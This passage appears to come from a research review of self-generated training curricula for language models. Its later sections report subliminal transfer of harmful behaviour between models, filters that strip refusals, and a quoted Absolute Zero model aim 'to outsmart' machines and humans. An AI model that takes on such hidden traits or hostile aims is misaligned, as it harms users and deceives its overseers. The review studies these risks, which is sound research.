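1. An embedding model converts about 12,500 problems from MATH into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 128 groups, which often correspond to topics.
2. Each new question goes into the nearest cluster.
3. After every batch, the visit count of each cluster becomes 0.99 times the old count plus 0.01 times the number of new questions in it.
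4. The counts carry over from one round to the next, so a cluster that was crowded in round one still counts as crowded at the start of round two.

For a question with pass rate $p$ in cluster $c$, the reward is

$$r = g(p)\left(1 + 5e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}\right), \qquad g(p) = 1 - \frac{|p - 0.75|}{0.4}$$

where $n_c$ is the cluster's visit count and $\bar{n}$ the average count over all clusters. Outside the range from 0.5 to 0.9, $g(p)$ is zero. Three cases show how difficulty and rarity trade off:

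| Pass rate | Cluster | $g(p)$ | Multiplier for rarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Visited an average amount | 1 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 0.75 | Visited three times as often | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.55 | Never visited | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |

A question of ideal difficulty loses more than half its reward if its cluster is crowded. A question in a new cluster can get slightly more reward than an ideally difficult one in an average cluster, even if its difficulty is far from the target. The reward multiplies the scores for difficulty and rarity, so a rare question gets nothing if its pass rate is outside the range. Invalid questions can still be rewarded, because the pass rate comes from the solver's own vote. An unanswerable question gets the full difficulty score if three quarters of the answers happen to agree.

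Prism's one other change is to train each round's questioner from the latest solver, which hasn't picked up the previous questioner's tendencies. R-Zero trains each new questioner from the previous one.

Mishra then counted how widely the questions spread over the 128 clusters:

| Questioner | Clusters used | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
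| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

Prism's figures are less impressive than they look, because the clusters used to measure it also determine its reward. A measure that Prism didn't train on would be more convincing. The comparison between R-Zero and the untrained model doesn't have this problem, and shows that R-Zero's training narrowed the questions. One cluster held 951 of them, nearly 50 times the average.

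Prism also scored higher than R-Zero on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| AMC | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Minerva Math | 52.9 | 56.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| **Average** | 49.9 | 52.5 |

This is probably not a controlled comparison. Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, but five of the seven R-Zero scores match those in *R-Diverse* to the second decimal place. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so these scores probably come from published results. If so, some of the 2.6-point lead could come from other differences in training, such as Prism's four rounds.

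The test of individual components is also weak. On MATH-500, the reward for rare clusters alone raised the score from 79.6 to 80.5, or about four problems out of 500. Starting from the solver alone lowered it to 79.1, and the two together gave 81.0. Changing the 5 in the reward formula to 1, 3 or 8 gave 78.3, 79.8 and 78.8, so Prism did worse than R-Zero with two of these three settings.

Prism's map comes from human-written problems, so the system uses human data, though not human answers. It can't reward a topic that MATH lacks, or a question that combines topics in a new way. Mishra tested it only on mathematics and with one base model, so the results don't show whether a broader set of questions would help the model in other subjects.

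### Varied questions, narrow answers

A solver's behaviour can narrow even when the questions don't. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) showed this with tic-tac-toe and three variants on larger boards. In these games, a search program can list all the best moves in a position, and there are often several.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two datasets. One gave a single best move for each position, and the other gave every best move as a separate example. Both had the same positions and number of examples, so the questions were equally varied. They then sampled eight moves from the trained models in each of 200 positions per game.

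Training on single moves made the model more accurate, but it also made it play nearly the same move every time. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since a better player makes fewer bad moves. To allow for this, Sha and colleagues worked out the greatest variety possible at a given accuracy. In a position with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them best, a player who picks a best move with probability $p$ can have an entropy of at most

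$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Take a position with six legal moves, three of them best. At 80% accuracy, the maximum is 2.31 bits. A perfect player can still have 1.58 bits by choosing evenly among the three best moves, while one who always picks the same best move has zero.

The models trained on single moves fell well below this maximum, mostly in the first few passes through the data, before they had become very accurate. Training on all the best moves kept much more variety. It reduced accuracy only slightly when the model reasoned before moving, but often made the model less accurate when it moved without reasoning.

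Like training, reasoning before choosing a move reduced variety. It did so in 21 of 24 comparisons, including those with the untrained model, and often didn't improve accuracy. Sha and colleagues suggest that a slight preference for one move grows stronger as the model generates reasoning that supports it.

The experiment used only small games and one main model, but it isolates the effect of the answers unusually well. It also suggests that including several different correct solutions to each problem could reduce narrowing in SFT on evolved prompts. RLVR rewards every correct solution but can still narrow a model, as Cheng and colleagues found when they counted strategies.

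### Strong skills grow and weak ones shrink

An average score can hide narrowing if a model gets better at some skills and worse at others. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in models that write their own instructions for SFT, in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. In each generation, the current model writes new instructions and GPT-5-mini supplies checked answers. The team then trains the original model again on a human-written set plus all the synthetic data so far.

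Luo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing to estimate a model's skills. A language model tags each problem with the skills it needs, and the tested model's pattern of right and wrong answers indicates which skills it has. On GSM8K, self-generated data made Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at problems about data and money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak. They call this a "polarization of competence" and saw a similar pattern on other datasets.

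Overall scores did not collapse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.5 on four benchmarks before training and 43.9 after five generations with Self-Instruct, but it reached 44.6 when trained on the human-written set alone. Both runs used the same human-written examples, so the generated instructions appear to have cancelled part of their benefit. The difference was small, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, but it went the same way in all five models tested.

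Their remedy, KITE, has the model write questions that target its weak skills. It also raises the chance of less likely words, to avoid stock phrasing. From 2,000 candidate questions, it keeps 500 to which the model gives several plausible but different answers. The resulting set beat the human-written set by 0.7 to 1.0 points in all five models. In a longer run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scores rose for nine generations, though by less each time.

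When the team stopped aiming KITE at weak skills but kept the rest of the method, the Llama-3-8B average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untrained model. So the choice of what to ask about affected the result. The team didn't estimate the model's skills again afterwards, so it is unknown whether KITE improved the weak ones. The original estimates were also rough, because the team assumed fixed rates for lucky guesses and careless errors.

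### Cases where variety held or grew

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined Absolute Zero with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base models were ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore have cost these models little or none of their range. (The test had limited power, so it doesn't rule out a loss.)

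Entropy fell during training. It fell less when Chae and colleagues stopped training the questioner, but they attribute the smaller drop to fewer updates rather than better questions. Replacing Absolute Zero's reward with R-Zero's had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

Training on evolved problems has sometimes coincided with more varied output from the solver. EvoTD raised pass@8 on all five of its main tests, and in VeriEvol the model's entropy stayed higher with evolved prompts than with the originals. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) tested this more directly by training the same model by RLVR on different problem sets. When the set included new variations and changed periodically, entropy fell more slowly and pass@32 improved, especially around each change.

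That is the closest thing here to a direct link between the variety of problems and the variety of solutions. However, *Beyond Pass@1* uses the model's correct solutions to write variations of existing problems and keeps the original answers, so the new problems are much like those that R-Diverse penalizes. The benefit may have come from not repeating exactly the same problems, rather than from training on new kinds of problem.

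Seeds can also broaden what a model asks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 questions in each of several ways. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. The 175 human-written seed tasks behind Self-Instruct scored 20.0, and questions generated by prompting with a dataset as the seed scored 29.1. Evolving one seed at a time, the method closest to Evol-Instruct, produced questions about as varied as the seeds. The generated sets had more room for variety because they were almost six times as large as the seed set. The team didn't train a model on any of them.

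### Do narrow questions cause narrow behaviour?

The best evidence on why R-Zero declines is in *Questioning the Questions*, because Li and colleagues tested repetition and invalid questions separately. Their system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled. If most of the solver's attempts reject a question, the questioner gets a negative reward. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others from the batch, and the question earns nothing if any of them is of the same type. If a share $q$ of the batch is of that type, the chance of passing is about

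$$(1-q)^8$$

which is 43% when $q$ is 10% and 6% when it is 30%. Changing the numbers or the wording doesn't help a question to pass, as long as the base model recognises the type.

| Version | Best mathematics average in five rounds |
|---|---|
| R-Quest | 51.6 |
| Without the check for repetition | 51.0 |
| Without the check for validity | 50.3 |
| Without either (R-Zero) | 49.1 |

The difference became clearer when training continued to ten rounds. R-Quest finished at 51.9, while R-Zero fell to 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2. Removing the validity check made scores collapse in the later rounds, while removing the repetition check led to a gentler decline that stayed above the untrained model's score. Invalid questions therefore seem to have done more harm than repetition.

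Many of R-Zero's questions were invalid. GPT-5.6-Sol classified 76.5% of first-round questions as valid, but only 39.5% of fifth-round questions. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the difficulty filter, it classified only 27.6% as valid. The filter keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly disagree, and ambiguous or contradictory questions easily produce disagreement.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, the team trained a model on 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones, then repeated the run with the 507 repaired. The model averaged 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. This is good evidence that the invalid questions caused the difference, since the repairs changed the topics and difficulty as little as possible. No matching experiment tests the effect of repetition by replacing repeated questions with varied ones that are equally valid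 and equally hard.

More variety doesn't always help, either. When the team compared each question with sixteen others instead of eight, the five most common question types' share of round four fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but mathematics scores were lower in every round. They suggest the stricter check also blocks harder versions of familiar problems, which a solver needs to progress.

*DARC* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve variety at all. In its simplified model, questions differ only in difficulty $\tau$, and a solver of ability $\phi$ succeeds with probability

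$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi - \tau)}}$$

The questioner's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, which requires matching $\tau$ to $\phi$. But $\phi$ changes whenever the solver trains, so a question that was slightly too hard can become slightly too easy, which reverses the direction of the questioner's next update. *DARC* argues that this makes training the two together unstable and that they should train separately. Such a model has no topics, so the instability can't come from losing them. R-Quest remained stable for ten rounds, which shows that training the two roles in alternation can work in practice, at least with one 4-billion-parameter model and some outside help at the start.

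These results all concern accuracy. The papers on R-Diverse, Prism and R-Quest don't count the strategies their solvers use or report how many problems the solvers can solve with many attempts. Narrow questions could plausibly leave a solver with fewer methods, and Cheng and colleagues' theorem predicts this when all the training problems favour the same strategy. But this is still mostly an assumption, and the board games show that a model can lose variety for other reasons. A direct test would train one solver on a few types of question and another on many, matching the number of questions, their validity and their pass rates, and then compare the strategies the solvers use on new problems.

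## What else does a model take on from generated training data?

Generated data can also change habits that reasoning benchmarks don't measure, such as how readily a model refuses a request.

### Refusals that the filter removes

One rule in *WizardLM* discards a prompt if its answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which also removes short refusals.

Suppose ChatGPT refuses 90 out of 100 dangerous requests with a short apology and answers the other ten. The filter removes all 90 refusals, so the student trains on ten dangerous requests, each with a helpful answer. The filter would keep refusals that are longer than 80 words or don't contain "sorry", so the real imbalance would be smaller.

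The rule can also remove honest answers to flawed questions. If ChatGPT had answered the question about the speed of sound in a vacuum with an apology and a short explanation, the rule would have removed the example.

All this follows from the wording of the rule, which doesn't show how much WizardLM's behaviour changed. Few of the Alpaca seeds are likely to evolve into dangerous requests, which limits the harm. A direct test would be to train one student on the filtered data and another on the same data with the discarded examples put back, then compare how often each refuses harmful requests.

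Keeping refusals in the data may not be enough to preserve a model's tendency to refuse. Ren and colleagues' models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after SFT on long mathematics solutions, even though the solutions contained no harmful requests.

### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a successor to WizardLM trained on evolved data from dozens of domains, and withdrew it within hours. The WizardLM team explained on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step before release, because it had not released a model for months and didn't know the new process. The team promised to finish the test quickly and re-release the model.

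404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model by then and that it soon spread across the internet.

The episode is evidence of a lapse in procedure, but not evidence that WizardLM-2 wrote toxic text, or that evolved prompts would have been the cause if it did.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Some traits pass to a student model through data that contains no visible sign of them, so a filter that looks for apologies or toxic words can miss them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the output and fine-tuned the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its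 favourite animal much more often. The researchers also transferred misaligned behaviour (broadly, harmful or hostile answers) through numbers, code and written reasoning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number sequences per trait. As a control, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions. The effect appeared clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and less strongly in Gemma3-4B, but hardly at all in Ministral 8B.

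They also tested preferences for politicians. After training only on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. It also refused to name a favourite politician less often than the original and control models, which refused 20–25% of the time.

The results were uneven even within Qwen. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Traits also transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers.

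Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the problem. For the panda trait, a developer who looked through the numbers would see nothing about pandas. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stronger classifier might do better.

### Why the teacher and student usually need the same base model

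Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it processes text. If $h$ stands for these activations and $x$ for a prompt, the direction is the average change that the trait instruction causes:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

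For example, this shift makes the teacher favour cats and also makes it slightly more likely to produce certain numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by shifting its activations in the same direction, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the same numbers may correspond to an unrelated direction.

Several experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the matching shift in a trained student removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour. The direction also helped predict which traits would transfer. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to an untrained model never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

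The match between models is therefore important, but not strictly required. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports transferring positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin from one model family to another, using normal-looking text instead of numbers. The word choice in ordinary text may carry a faint slant that a different model could also pick up.

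### An artefact of the training method?

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

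The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At one rank, a student was trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher. It named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes the first result. It found that each rank needs its own learning rate (the size of each training step) and that training all the weights takes far more data. With both adjusted, the trait transferred at every rank. It also transferred when all the weights were trained, using up to a million examples. Training on 10,000 examples forty times worked less well than training on 25,800 different examples twice.

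So training all the weights makes subliminal learning harder but doesn't rule it out. The reply doesn't retest the effect of changing the system prompt, so that effect is still a good reason to doubt that a trait will appear in every setting. Developers looking for unwanted traits should test with several system prompts, including the one used in training.

More complicated abilities seem harder to pass on. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned a numerical prediction task and then wrote lists of unrelated words. A student could learn the task from these lists, but only when training also included the teacher's full probabilities for each next word.

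### A badly behaved teacher of mathematics

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a harmful trait instead of favourite animals, in a setup closer to reasoning training than number sequences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. This student learned from the teacher on either harmless general requests or problems from MATH.

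The table shows the share of the student's answers to medical and sports questions that were coherent but misaligned. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

| Training method | General requests | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

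Training on mathematics transferred much less of the misbehaviour, even though each pass through the data included about six times as many MATH examples. But the rates were still well above 6.7%. The table doesn't include a student taught the same mathematics by a well-behaved teacher, so some of the rise could be a side effect of the mathematics training.

On-policy distillation transferred misaligned behaviour even though the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for it. In another run, the student trained on the reference solutions from the MATH dataset, again with the teacher's probabilities, and its rate of misaligned behaviour was 21.8%. Checking the text for harmful content can't remove an influence that comes through the probabilities.

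A well-behaved teacher can also make a student less harmful. Askin and colleagues took students that already gave harmful answers and trained them on harmless general requests with an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought the rate of harmful answers close to that of the original model. A developer who uses a model to write training answers should therefore check how that model behaves outside the subject being taught.

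### When a model learns from its own copy

In a self-generated curriculum, the questioner and solver usually come from the same base model, which is the condition under which subliminal learning works best. But a trait can pass only if the two models differ. Suppose a model trains by SFT on text from an identical copy of itself, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability it gives to a text $x$. At the start of training, the average update is

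$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(x)\right] = \sum_x \nabla\pi(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The copy has nothing new to teach. This changes as soon as someone filters the text. If $f(x)$ is 1 for texts that the filter keeps and 0 for the rest, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[f(x)\nabla\log\pi(x)\right] = \nabla\Pr(\text{the filter keeps } x)$$

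Training then makes the model's responses more like those the filter keeps. With a rule like Evol-Instruct's, the model would learn to apologise less, whether or not anyone intended this.

The roles also stop being identical once training begins. In Absolute Zero, they share one set of weights, so a habit the model learns as questioner can affect it as solver without any subliminal channel. In R-Zero, the two models have separate weights, and the solver trains on its own answers and receives the questioner's text only as input. That route is weaker than the one in the owl experiment, where the student learned to reproduce the teacher's output.

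The closest match is when a fresh copy of a base model is the student, and SFT uses answers from a version of that model already trained with reinforcement learning. Such answers transferred reasoning well in Hou and colleagues' experiments, and they would probably transfer unwanted traits more easily too. None of these experiments tested subliminal learning in a self-generated curriculum, so the size of the risk is unknown.

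### Preferences that pass through a score

Reinforcement learning can transmit a trait even when the student is given no text from another model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge built from the student's base model, but made to prefer one animal, supplied the rewards for GRPO. To isolate the effect, they paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

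The student's preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's answers barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. In a further experiment, the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these tendencies appeared in the student's answers.

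The reward in these experiments was the probability the judge model assigned to the student's text, which probably carries more detail than a score out of ten. A verifier that only compares a final answer with a reference has no preference for particular animals to pass on, so the risk is more relevant to systems that add a model as judge, as J-Zero does.

Judges also have obvious preferences. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons that check for bias towards length, formatting or tone. Without written criteria, the models chose the better answer 36–54% of the time, which is about chance or worse. With criteria, they did so 64–84% of the time. A student model rewarded by a judge without criteria could learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

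### One worrying passage from Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama-3.1-8B model "occasionally" produced worrying reasoning during Absolute Zero training, which they call an "uh-oh moment". Yu and colleagues quote the text, in which the model describes its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a hostile goal. One passage can show that a model can produce such text, but not how often it does so or whether training made it more likely. Finding out would require comparing the rates in many samples from before and after training. The wording may also partly reflect what the model was trained to do, since Absolute Zero rewards it for writing tasks that are hard to solve.

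Python checks the solver's answer and ignores the reasoning before it, so the reward doesn't penalize alarming reasoning when the answer is right. Yu and colleagues warn that repeated self-play could amplify such patterns, but they didn't measure this. A developer could test it by tracking refusals and samples of the model's reasoning after every round, alongside the mathematics scores.
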